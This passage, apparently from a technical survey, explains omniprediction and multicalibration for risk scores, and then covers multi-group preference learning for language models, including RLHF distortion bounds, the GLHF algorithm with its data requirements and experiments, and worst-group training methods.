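The remedy is to include user groups, which Detommaso and colleagues' method allows whenever the provider can tell who belongs to them. Language is the easiest case because it is visible in the prompt. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of more than 100 languages, found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. Education is harder because few providers record it. If a model guesses it from the user's writing, the guarantee covers only the people the model guesses to be less educated.

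## One prediction for users with different goals

Even when a confidence score is right for every group, each user still has to decide what to do with it. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, describe a common situation in which one organisation has the data and statistical skill, and many other people act on its forecasts. Weather services and public health agencies work this way, and so would a chatbot provider that published the probability that an answer contains an error. The provider cannot train a separate model for each user, and it usually doesn't know how much their mistakes harm them.

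### Two thresholds for one risk score

Suppose a hospital has a score v for the probability that a patient has a blocked artery. A family doctor uses it to decide whom to send for a scan, and counts a missed blockage as four times as bad as a needless scan. A cardiologist uses the same score to decide whom to examine with a catheter, which is riskier, and counts a missed blockage and a needless procedure as equally bad. If a needless scan or procedure costs 1, these are the average costs per patient:

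| | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | Act when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 1 − v | 4v | v ≥ 0.2 |
| Cardiologist | 1 − v | v | v ≥ 0.5 |

For the doctor, the two options have equal expected loss when 1 − v = 4v, which gives a threshold of v = 0.2. For the cardiologist, they are equal when 1 − v = v, which gives v = 0.5. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case.

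Suppose 1,000 patients all have a score of 30%, but the true rate is 10% among 600 of them and 60% among the other 400. In total, 300 patients have a blockage, so the score is calibrated. Based on this score, the doctor scans all 1,000 patients and the cardiologist treats none of them. If they knew the true rates, both would act only on the 400 high-risk patients.

| | Cost with the score | Cost with the true rates |
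|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 700 needless scans = 700 | 160 needless scans + 4 × 60 missed = 400 |
| Cardiologist | 300 missed = 300 | 160 needless procedures + 60 missed = 220 |

The same error harms different patients depending on who reads the score. The doctor sends 600 low-risk patients for scans, and the cardiologist leaves 400 high-risk patients untreated. An error matters to a user only when the score and the true rate fall on opposite sides of that user's threshold. If the score were 30% and the true rate 45%, both users would still make the right decision.

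### Why one classifier cannot serve both

Machine learning practitioners usually choose a loss function first and then train a model to minimise it. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) show why a model trained for one user may be useless to another. Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1, and the chance of the outcome is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). The doctor should act when x₁ is at least a quarter of x₂, and the cardiologist when x₁ is at least x₂.

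Each of these rules compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, but the weights differ. The cardiologist's sum is x₁ − x₂. It ranks a patient with features (0.1, 0.5) above one with (0.4, 1), although their true risks are 17% and 29%. The doctor should scan only the patient with (0.4, 1), but no cut-off on the cardiologist's sum selects that patient alone. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't fix this because they never reverse the order of two patients.

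A predictor for both users therefore has to keep more information than either user's rule does. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) reports that earlier efficient methods for a problem of this kind combine about 1/ε² weighted sums, where ε is the tolerance. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 sums for a tolerance of 0.1. It was an open question whether a single sum might be enough.

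### Omniprediction

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor that can serve a whole family of losses an *omnipredictor*. Let L(y, a) be a user's loss from action a when the outcome is y. Someone who trusts a prediction v completely will choose the action with the lowest average loss,

k_L(v) = the action a that minimises v · L(1, a) + (1 − v) · L(0, a).

For the doctor, k_L(v) is "scan" when v is at least 0.2. Given a benchmark class H of rules that turn features directly into actions, p is an omnipredictor if

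E[ L(y, k_L(p(x))) ] ≤ ( minimum over h in H of E[ L(y, h(x)) ] ) + ε, for every loss L in the family.

The best rule h can differ for each loss, but the predictor p must be the same for all of them. Once p exists, a new user needs only their own loss function, with no further data or training. A hospital could use the same score for a treatment invented after it trained the model.

The true probabilities would satisfy this definition for every loss and every benchmark, but nobody can learn them in general. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that without a benchmark class, serving every possible user well is about as hard as estimating everyone's true probability. With ten continuous features, reaching an average error of 0.1 could then require on the order of a trillion examples, even if the probabilities change smoothly with the features. Comparing the predictor only with the rules in H makes the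 problem tractable.

### Why multicalibration is enough

Suppose the predictor is multicalibrated over a family that includes, for each rule in H, the group of people on whom the rule acts and the group on whom it does not. The doctor scans everyone with a prediction of 30%, at an average cost of 0.7. A rival rule might leave some of these people out. Multicalibration means that about 30% of those left out also have a blockage, so the average cost of not scanning them is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The rival therefore can't do better than the doctor among people with this prediction. The same reasoning applies to every other prediction and to the cardiologist, even though training used neither user's costs.

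Some actions are a matter of degree, such as the dose of a drug. Gopalan and colleagues then use a version of multicalibration in which, among people with the same prediction, a rival rule's dose must be uncorrelated with the outcome. Their proof has three steps:

1. Replace the rival's varied doses by two averages, one for the people with the outcome and one for the people without it. This cannot raise the loss if the loss is *convex*, which means that an average dose is never worse than the mix of doses it replaces.
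2. Because dose and outcome are uncorrelated, the two averages are almost equal, so a single dose for everybody with this prediction does nearly as well.
3. The best single dose for people with an event rate of v is k_L(v), which is what the user already chooses.

The argument requires the loss to be convex. A rule could give people without the outcome a mixture of very high and very low doses with an unremarkable average, and a non-convex loss could be lower for that mixture than for the average dose itself.

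### Outcomes that pass for real ones

A different way to reach omniprediction starts from a question about what a probability for one person could mean, given that each person's outcome happens only once. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose to judge a predictor by whether its simulated outcomes pass for real ones. To simulate an outcome, flip a coin that comes up 1 with probability p(x). A *test* A looks at a record and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if

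| P[ A(x, real outcome) = 1 ] − P[ A(x, simulated outcome) = 1 ] | ≤ ε, for every test A in a chosen family.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or simulated ones, and tries to tell which it has. What the board can demand depends on what it can see:

- If it sees only files and outcomes, the guarantee is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
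- If it also sees each patient's prediction, the guarantee is equivalent to multicalibration.
- If it can ask for predictions about patients it makes up, or read the program's code, the guarantee is stronger than multicalibration and much more expensive.

For the first two levels, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough, where s is the size of the largest test. If a test can query the predictor q times, the size in Dwork and colleagues' construction grows to s times q raised to a power of order 1/ε². Under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, no construction can make the size polynomial. Dwork and colleagues argue from this gap that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, instead of seeing only its past predictions.

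*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) connects these tests to omniprediction. In the simulated world, p gives the true probabilities by construction, so no rule can beat a user who acts on p. If the user's loss and the rival rule's loss are both about the same in the real world, the user does nearly as well as the rival there too. For any rule a(x), whether the user's or a rival's,

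real loss − simulated loss = E[ (y − p(x)) · ( L(1, a(x)) − L(0, a(x)) ) ].

For the doctor, the last bracket is −1 for patients who get a scan and 4 for the rest. The two losses therefore match if the average prediction is right both among the patients the rule selects for a scan and among those it doesn't. The doctor's own rule divides patients by whether their score is above or below 0.2, so calibration on the whole population is enough. Multiaccuracy is enough for a rival's rule, because the two groups are then defined by a rule in H.

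A predictor that is calibrated overall and multiaccurate for H can thus serve users with any bounded loss, convex or not, when the rules in H give yes/no answers. Achieving both properties takes less computation than multicalibration. The 2022 algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating the predictions for everyone. Both steps lower the squared error, so it does not need many more searches than multiaccuracy alone.

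The paper's own guarantee, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, requires the rival's loss minus the user's loss to be about the same in both worlds. This guarantee implies omniprediction, but an omnipredictor may not satisfy it.

### An omnipredictor can get the average wrong

Most methods for omniprediction work by enforcing calibration or multiaccuracy, but in October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved that an omnipredictor need not have either property. Its average prediction can differ from the average outcome by at least 0.25, which violates even the weakest group guarantee, accuracy for the population as a whole.

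**Moving an omnipredictor's predictions towards the true probabilities always gives another omnipredictor**, even if the size of the move differs from person to person. This is because each user decides by comparing the prediction with a threshold. If the old prediction and the true probability were on the same side of the threshold, the new prediction is on that side too, so the decision stays the same. If they were on opposite sides, the old decision was wrong, and the move either corrects it or leaves it unchanged.

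Suppose the omnipredictor's average absolute error is α. Its overestimates and underestimates together contribute α, so one kind contributes at least α/2. If we replace the predictions that err in the other direction with the truth, the remaining errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the average prediction is off by at least α/2.

**An omnipredictor can be far from the truth.** Suppose the features completely determine the outcome, but the function is so complicated that no rule in H is noticeably correlated with it. Predicting one half for everyone is then multicalibrated for H, so it is an omnipredictor for convex losses that don't change too abruptly. Every true probability is 0 or 1, so α is one half and the average can be off by a quarter.

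In the earlier example with k yes/no traits, the outcome is 1 exactly when the number of "yes" answers is odd, and each benchmark rule looks at fewer than k traits. Suppose the prediction stays at 50% for people with an even number and rises to 100% for people with an odd number. No user is worse off than before, but the average prediction is now 75%, while only half of the population has the outcome. A hospital that used the average to plan for 1,000 patients would expect 750 cases and get 500.

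Ordinary recalibration would fix this example. Nobody with a prediction of 50% has the outcome, so recalibration would change that prediction to 0 and make the predictor perfect. But the definition of omniprediction does not require this change. Serving many goals does not by itself protect groups, so a developer who wants to do both has to check for each separately.

By contrast, Casacuberta and colleagues show that loss outcome indistinguishability does require forms of calibration and multiaccuracy. Their argument uses a *neutral action*, one whose loss is the same whatever happens. Under squared error, for example, predicting one half always has a loss of 0.25. A rival who always takes the neutral action has the same loss in the real and simulated worlds, so any mismatch when the user is compared with that rival must come from the user's own loss. The user's loss therefore has to match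 across the two worlds, which is a form of calibration. Once it does, the loss of every other rule in H has to match as well, which is a form of multiaccuracy.

The altered predictor in the example fails this requirement. Its squared error is 0.125 with both real and simulated outcomes. A rival that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.5 with real outcomes and 0.75 with simulated ones, so the altered predictor's advantage is 0.375 with real outcomes but 0.625 with simulated ones.

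### Fewer examples for more users

If omniprediction is a weaker requirement than calibration, it might also need less data. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that it does for *proper losses*, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Scoring a prediction by the loss from the decision it leads to always gives a proper loss. Apart from some technical exceptions, every bounded proper loss is a weighted mixture of threshold losses like the doctor's and the cardiologist's, so a predictor that works for every threshold loss also works for these bounded proper losses. Under mild conditions, checking 100 evenly spaced thresholds instead of all of them adds at most 0.01 to the error.

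Their method first trains a separate rule for each threshold and then merges the rules into one predictor. With only the doctor and the cardiologist, it works like this:

| Doctor's rule | Cardiologist's rule | Merged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Act | Above 0.5 |
| Act | Do not act | Between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Do not act | Do not act | 0.2 or below |
| Do not act | Act | Whichever of these ranges contains the observed rate |

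The last row is a contradiction, since no probability is both below 0.2 and above 0.5. It can arise because each rule is only the best in a limited class. The method resolves it by measuring how often the outcome occurs among the people concerned.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and the richness of the benchmark class, this method needs about 10,000 examples to reach an error of 0.01, the same as for a single loss. Any method that makes the predictor both calibrated and multiaccurate needs at least about 100,000. Methods designed to meet those two conditions also did worse in experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts. Casacuberta and colleagues add that this difference in sample size depends on measuring calibration error in the usual way, by adding up the errors at every prediction value. A weaker form of calibration, combined with multiaccuracy, needs no more data than omniprediction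 does.

The saving also applies when data arrive in sequence. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) covers this setting, where each user's total excess loss must grow more slowly than the number of forecasts. Noarov and Roth note that the average excess loss can fall as 1/√T over T rounds, a rate that is impossible for calibration.

### Many losses and many groups together

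*Omnipredictors* also extends the guarantee to groups. If the predictor is multicalibrated for every combination of a group and a benchmark rule, it is an omnipredictor within each group. The doctor can then weigh errors differently for different age groups.

Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, achieve a similar result with less data. They describe a hospital where intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries care about different errors and about different, overlapping groups of patients. A *panpredictor* has to satisfy, for every loss L in a broad family and every group g,

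average loss in g ≤ ( lowest average loss in g of any rule in H ) + ε / √μ,

where the user acts on the prediction as before and μ is the group's mass. The tolerance is looser for small groups, but much less so than when an error limit is divided by μ itself. For a group with 1% of the population, a margin of 0.1 requires ε = 0.01.

The original method needed about 1/ε² examples if the predictor could make random choices and 1/ε³ if it could not. Noarov and Roth have since reduced the second figure to 1/ε² as well. At ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples, of which about 100 come from the 1% group. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the numbers of groups and benchmark rules, and adding more losses increases it by almost nothing. By comparison, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples.

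The saving comes from *step calibration*. Ordinary calibration checks the people at each prediction value separately, so with 100 values each check may cover only 1% of the sample. Step calibration checks everyone whose prediction is at or below a cut-off, which is a much larger pool for most cut-offs. A user with a threshold only needs to know which side of it a patient is on, so errors that cancel within the pool don't harm that user. The method applies the check within each group, and also to the people for whom a benchmark rule gives a low value.

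The definition of panprediction allows the average prediction in a group to be wrong, because moving predictions towards the truth cannot raise the loss in any group. Step calibration rules this out, since with the cut-offs at their maximum it requires the average prediction in each group to be about right. A developer who calls a model a panpredictor should therefore also say how they made it one. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a learner needs more data if it can search the groups and rules only through an oracle like the one described earlier.

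### When the advice changes the adviser

All these guarantees assume that the outcome does not depend on how anybody uses the prediction. That is reasonable for an artery that is already blocked, but less reasonable when the system's performance depends on a person who reads its advice. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, extend omniprediction to this case. In their example, an AI system diagnoses a patient and can rely on its own diagnosis or consult a physician. If it consults the physician, it chooses what to show them, such as a confidence score or a warning, and how to combine the two opinions. Showing high confidence may lead the physician to agree too easily.

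For each option the system has, their model jointly predicts the final diagnosis and the true one. Suppose it predicts an error rate of 10% if the AI decides alone, 7% if the physician first sees a confident diagnosis, and 4% if the physician sees a warning instead. Showing the warning is the best option as long as the hospital considers a consultation less of a burden than 0.06 errors. If specialists become busier or some errors become more serious, the hospital changes how it weighs consultations and errors, and the system recalculates its choice without retraining.

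Gao and colleagues tested this method on simulated people based on real interaction data, on records of radiologists working with AI, and on house prices. It did about as well as the comparison methods, or better. But the training data must cover the different ways of presenting advice, because a hospital that has always shown the confidence score has no evidence about how its physicians would respond to a warning.

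### What the users must share

Omniprediction lets users disagree about how bad different errors are, but they must want to predict the same outcome. If the intensive-care doctor wants to know who will die within 12 hours and the actuary wants to know who will have a heart attack within ten years, they need two predictors.

When the outcome is a quantity, one predicted number may not be enough, even for users who care about the same outcome. Gopalan and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 with probability 40% and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. A user who wants to minimise the squared error should predict the mean, 0.54, and a user who wants to minimise the absolute error should predict the median, about 0.83. (The paper gives the mean as 0.45, apparently by mistake.) Users can't work out either number from the other, so the predictor has to describe the whole distribution.

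A chatbot's users may not share an outcome they all care about. The probability that an answer contains a factual error is useful to all of them, even if some mind errors more than others. But if one user wants a blunt answer and another wants a gentle one, they will disagree about which answer is better, and a single probability that an answer is better can't lead to the right response for both, whatever threshold each user applies.

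## Learning from preferences when users belong to several groups

A system that can tell its users apart can give some a blunt answer and others a gentle one. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method for learning who should get which answer, with a guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. It is the most direct attempt so far to bring multi-group guarantees to alignment.

Developers mostly learn what users want from pairwise comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer fits one scoring function to everybody's choices and trains the language model to give answers with high scores. If users disagree, the scores describe what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the scoring function with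 a search for a *lottery*, meaning a set of probabilities for the available answers, that no other lottery would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose that every user values every answer at some number U between 0 and 1, the answer's *utility* for that user. Gölz and colleagues assume that

P[ user picks a over b ] = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (U(a) − U(b)))).

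This is the Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. They judge a method by its *distortion*:

distortion = welfare of the best fixed lottery / welfare achieved,

where welfare is the average utility and the best lottery is the one that somebody who knew all the utilities would choose. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what that lottery would give them.

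Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons can hide how much people care. Suppose β is 4. For 17% of users, one special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. For the other 83%, the special answer is worth nothing and all the others are worth 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the 17% almost always pick it and the 83% pick the other one about 60% of the time, so each answer wins half of the comparisons. Two ordinary answers also tie, so the data look like coin flips whichever answer is special. If there are many answers, the learner will probably miss the special one. Giving everyone the special answer produces a welfare of 0.17, compared with 0.083 for any other answer.

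Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

even with unlimited data. Nash learning reaches this limit.

| β | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Worst-case distortion | Share of the best welfare guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
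| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

More reliable choices make the worst case worse because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer an answer. People who pick an answer only 60% of the time must prefer it mildly, but when β is very high, mild and strong preferences produce the same choices.

RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β for large β, twice the limit. The distortion can grow exponentially with β if the developer also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually do. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Oko and colleagues that capping the fitted scores can reduce the distortion to a constant multiple of β.

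### Why separate training fails

These results concern one lottery for everybody. Running Nash learning separately in each group works only if the groups do not overlap. Suppose groups A and B contain three equally common kinds of user, and there are two answers, X and Y:

| | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 0 | 0.2 |
| In both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only in B | 0 | 1 |

The best single answer for group A is X, with a welfare of 0.4, and the best for group B is Y, with a welfare of 0.5. Separate training gives X to people only in A and Y to people only in B, but it doesn't determine what to give people in both. If people in both get Y, nobody in group A receives anything they value. If they get an equal mix, group A's welfare is 0.2, a distortion of 2. If they get X, A's welfare is 0.4 and B's is 0.9, so both groups do at least as well as with their own best single answer.

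Training separately for each combination of groups would avoid the overlap, but most combinations would contain too few users to learn from. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on serving people who disagree, warns that finer divisions add sampling uncertainty and encourage unsupported assumptions about a group's members.

### One specialist per group

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns all the groups together from one comparison per user. It works on one prompt with a fixed set of answers.

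1. Give each group a *specialist*, which consists of a lottery and a weight. All the lotteries start at a reference lottery, such as the original model's mix of answers, and all the weights start equal.
2. When a user arrives, average the lotteries of the specialists for that user's groups. Specialists with higher weights count for more.
3. Draw one answer from this mixture and another at random from the remaining answers, and ask the user to pick.
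4. Update the specialist of every group the user belongs to. Its lottery moves towards the winner and away from the loser. Its weight rises if its lottery did better than the mixture in this comparison and falls if it did worse.
5. If a lottery has moved too far from the reference, pull it back to the permitted distance.
6. Repeat for the next user. The finished system averages the mixtures from all the rounds.

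Suppose a user belongs to two groups whose specialists currently count equally:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Specialist 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Mixture | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Score if the user picks b over a | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |

The algorithm sets the scores so that the mixture's average score is zero, here 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0. A win for an answer the mixture rarely gives gets a high score because it is evidence that the mixture should change. Specialist 1 gets 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × 0.75 = −0.125 and loses weight, while specialist 2 gets +0.125 and gains weight, and both lotteries shift towards b.

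The gains and losses in weight cancel in each round, so the total weight grows only through adjustments to the learning rates, and at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A specialist can't keep beating the mixture among its own group's members, because its weight would eventually exceed this total. Within each group, the updates in step 4 ensure that no fixed lottery beats the specialist by much. Therefore, no fixed lottery can beat the mixture by much in any group. The structure resembles the sleeping-experts method for prediction.

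The permitted distance in step 5 is a limit on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the limit is 0.5 and the reference probabilities of four answers are equal, the system can give any one answer at most about 73% of the time. The best fixed lottery for each group must obey the same limit.

### From comparisons to welfare

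The main theorem is about winning margins. Take the answers a user would get from some fixed lottery and compare them with the system's answers. The *margin* is the lottery's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, averaged over a group. With probability at least 1 − δ, no permitted lottery has a margin above

ε = 8 · √( RH / (Tμ) ) + 8 · RH / (Tμ)

in any group, where T is the number of comparisons and μ is the group's share of the population. For m answers, R is m − 1 if the algorithm chooses pairs as in step 3, known as *active sampling*, and m(m − 1)/2 if it chooses pairs at random. The last quantity is

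H = τ + ln(2K/δ) + ln( K · (1 + ½ · ln(T + 1)) ),

where τ is the KL limit and K is the number of groups. (The final term counts as 1 if it would be smaller.) This result holds however users make their choices.

Turning margins into welfare does require the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 4, a small gap in utility adds to the margin at a rate of 2 per unit, but a full gap of 1 produces a margin of only 0.964. Comparisons can therefore give mild preferences up to 2/0.964 = 2.07 times as much weight per unit as strong ones, which is exactly D(4). For every group, it follows that

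welfare achieved ≥ (welfare of the group's best fixed lottery) / D(β) − 2ε/β.

As the data grow, ε shrinks to zero and the distortion in every group simultaneously falls to at most D(β), the limit for a single population.

The bound is much better for groups whose members agree. A group's *shortfall* is the average utility its members would get from their personal favourites minus the average they get from the group's best fixed lottery. Brodkey and colleagues prove that hidden intensity reduces welfare by at most (D(β) − 1) times the shortfall. For β = 4, a group with a best welfare of 0.7 and a shortfall of 0.05 loses at most about 0.054, so its distortion is at most 1.08 once ε is negligible. In the coin-flip example, a group of just the 17% would pick the special answer 98% of the time, and the algorithm would find it easily.

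The KL limit can weaken the bound on distortion even when all members agree. If they all value one answer at 1 and the others at 0, but the limit lets the system give that answer only 73% of the time, the shortfall is 0.27 and the bound rises to about 1.7.

Good results in every group don't guarantee a good result overall. Suppose everyone wants answer X, but in the example with groups A and B, only the people in both receive it. Each group gets half of its possible welfare, but the whole population gets only a third, because both groups count the same well-served people. A developer can prevent this by listing "everyone" as one of the groups.

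### Six million comparisons for one prompt

Brodkey and colleagues state all the constants, so a developer can work out how much data the theorem requires. For example, a developer might have four answers and 100 groups, the smallest with 5% of the population, and use active sampling, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence. Then R is 3 and H is about 15.6, and the margin ε falls to 0.1 after about 6.1 million comparisons. With that margin, a rival lottery could win at most 55% of comparisons if there are no ties. The 6.1 million comparisons must all concern the same prompt, and each must come from a different user.

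| Change to this example | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 million |
| 1,000 groups | 7.9 million |
| Pairs chosen at random | 12.3 million |
| Smallest group has 1% of the population | 31 million |
| 100 answers | 205 million |
| 100 answers and pairs chosen at random | 10 billion |

As in earlier sections, adding groups takes little extra data, but protecting small ones takes a lot. The number of possible answers affects the amount of data needed even more, and active sampling helps because it concentrates on answers the system is likely to give.

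Even 6.1 million comparisons give only a modest welfare guarantee. If β is 4 and a group's best lottery has a welfare of 0.6, the group is guaranteed only 0.6/2.07 − 0.05 = 0.24. A lower β raises the first term but also increases the amount subtracted, because noisier choices reveal less about utilities. With β = 1, reducing that amount to 0.05 would take about 97 million comparisons.

These are worst-case figures, and real users may be much easier to learn from. The experiments used far fewer comparisons, so their results don't depend on the theorem. For the coffee data below, the formula gives an ε of about 2.6, but no margin can exceed 1.

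### Coffee and the colour of the sky

The first experiment used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated the same four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues converted the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and used them to simulate one comparison per person. In the main test the higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin flip settled ties. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The algorithm received each person's groups and choice but not their ratings.

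The researchers set aside 375 people to help choose the groups. For each candidate group, they checked whether its preferences between pairs of coffees matched those of the whole sample. They then chose five groups by judgment and added a sixth that included everyone. Three of the five (people aged 45 or over, women, and people with little coffee expertise) had preferences that ran against the overall pattern, while the other two (parents and people who work from home) followed it. The researchers had also explored the data before setting anyone aside, so they describe the study as exploratory.

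In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 invented people who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. In each role, it rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Brodkey and colleagues combined the ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and again reserved about a tenth for choosing groups. This time they followed a fixed rule, taking the four groups whose preferences least matched the overall pattern and one group that was more typical. The five groups were the non-technical, the very technical, those who liked expressive writing, those who liked direct writing and the university-educated.

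The table gives the average distortion of the worst group, measured on people who were not in the training data.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Model-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No learning, all answers equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using the groups clearly helped, and the improvement over Nash learning was well outside the margin of error in both studies. The whole population lost nothing either. On coffee its distortion was 0.992 with groups and 1.005 with Nash learning. (A value below 1 is possible because a system that varies its answers can beat any fixed lottery.)

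Part of the coffee result comes from avoiding harm. In the last row, handing out the coffees at random served the worst group better than either method that learned one lottery for everyone. Those methods favoured the coffees most people liked, at the expense of groups with different tastes. When Brodkey and colleagues let the lotteries move further from equal probabilities, the worst group did better under GLHF with groups and worse under the other two methods. More training on the average user can therefore harm users with very different tastes.

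On the model-generated ratings, random answers did badly partly because a third of them were wrong. GLHF also had an easier task than it would with real users. The model had access to each invented person's traits when it rated the answers, so most of the groups were bound to predict preferences. The study shows that the algorithm can use traits that predict preferences, but not that real users' traits predict them.

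More realistic choices did not change the main result. With β = 4, GLHF with groups had a worst-group distortion of 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the model's ratings, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. With very noisy choices and random pairs, however, GLHF with groups did slightly worse on coffee than no learning, because about 3,000 comparisons were too few to overcome that much noise.

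Active sampling reduced the worst group's distortion by a further 0.01 on the coffee data and 0.03 on the model's ratings. On those ratings, it needed about 670 comparisons to do as well as random pairs did with about 1,350.

All of these comparisons are with methods that ignore groups. Brodkey and colleagues did not test GLHF against other methods that use them.

### Training for the worst-off group

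Most of those other methods try to improve the result for the worst-off group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), adds the user's group to the prompt and trains the model to minimise the largest loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts which of two answers a user preferred. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to comparisons from groups with high accumulated losses.

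Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small language model Gemma-2B. The method lowered the highest loss among the countries and narrowed the gap between them. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

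*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts users into clusters without needing a list of groups. It assigns each user to the scoring function that best fits their choices, refits the functions, and repeats. It then trains one language model for everybody, at each step improving the average score for the cluster that is currently worst off.

In a test with GPT-4 playing the users, a single scoring function predicted the choices of two equally large groups about equally well. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then found that, for the smaller group, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 60% of the time with MaxMin-RLHF and 45% with a single scoring function. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of that gap, but the pattern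 was the same for all three pairs of groups they tried.

Clustering is attractive when nobody has listed the groups, but it puts each user in only one cluster, so the groups can't overlap. It also needs several comparisons from each user, because a single choice is very little evidence of who else shares that user's tastes. GLHF needs only one comparison per user, but somebody has to supply the groups.

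MaxMin-RLHF learns each cluster's scoring function only from that cluster's comparisons, so it may badly misjudge what a small minority wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons, then only has to learn how much each group cares about each feature. In one experiment, both groups wanted short film reviews, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In another, both wanted correct solutions to maths problems, but the minority preferred long explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

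| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better than feature sharing once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that groups do not overlap, but sharing features could help GLHF, whose theorem does not use anything the groups have in common.

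The deeper difference is in what these methods aim for. Suppose that a system must give everyone the same answer:

| | Welfare of group A | Welfare of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Answer Y | 0.38 | 0.90 |

A method that maximises the lowest welfare chooses X, which gives A 0.02 more welfare than Y does but halves B's. Comparing each group's welfare with the best that group could get favours Y, because A's distortion is then only 1.05, while X would give B a distortion of 2. Even if the system can give the groups different answers, maximising the lowest welfare does not reward improving B's result once B is ahead of A.

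But a group's own best is a poor standard if none of the available answers suits the group. Worst-group training at least directs effort to that group, and many people would say the worst off should come first. A developer could also set a minimum level of welfare for particular groups, as Latham and Moharrami did in 2026, according to Brodkey and colleagues. That seems better suited to groups with urgent needs, such as patients who rely on a system for medical advice. However, no method can reach a minimum that the available answers do not allow.

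### How far the method reaches

GLHF covers only groups that somebody has listed, but the data requirement would allow a very long list, such as the 3.7 million groups defined by the values of any four of fifty yes/no traits. If all combinations of traits are equally common, each group contains about 6% of the population. The theorem would then require about 11.5 million comparisons for the earlier example, less than twice as many as for 100 groups.

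The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Every user belongs to 230,300 of these groups, and the algorithm has to update the specialist for each of them after every comparison. It has no equivalent of the weak agnostic learner, which can find a badly served group without checking them all. Storage also grows with the number of groups, because the finished system averages all the rounds and so has to keep every group's probabilities from each one. Even with 100 groups and four answers, saving 6.1 million rounds means storing about 2.4 billion probabilities. But serving a user takes little computation, because the system can pick one saved round at random and use its mixture.

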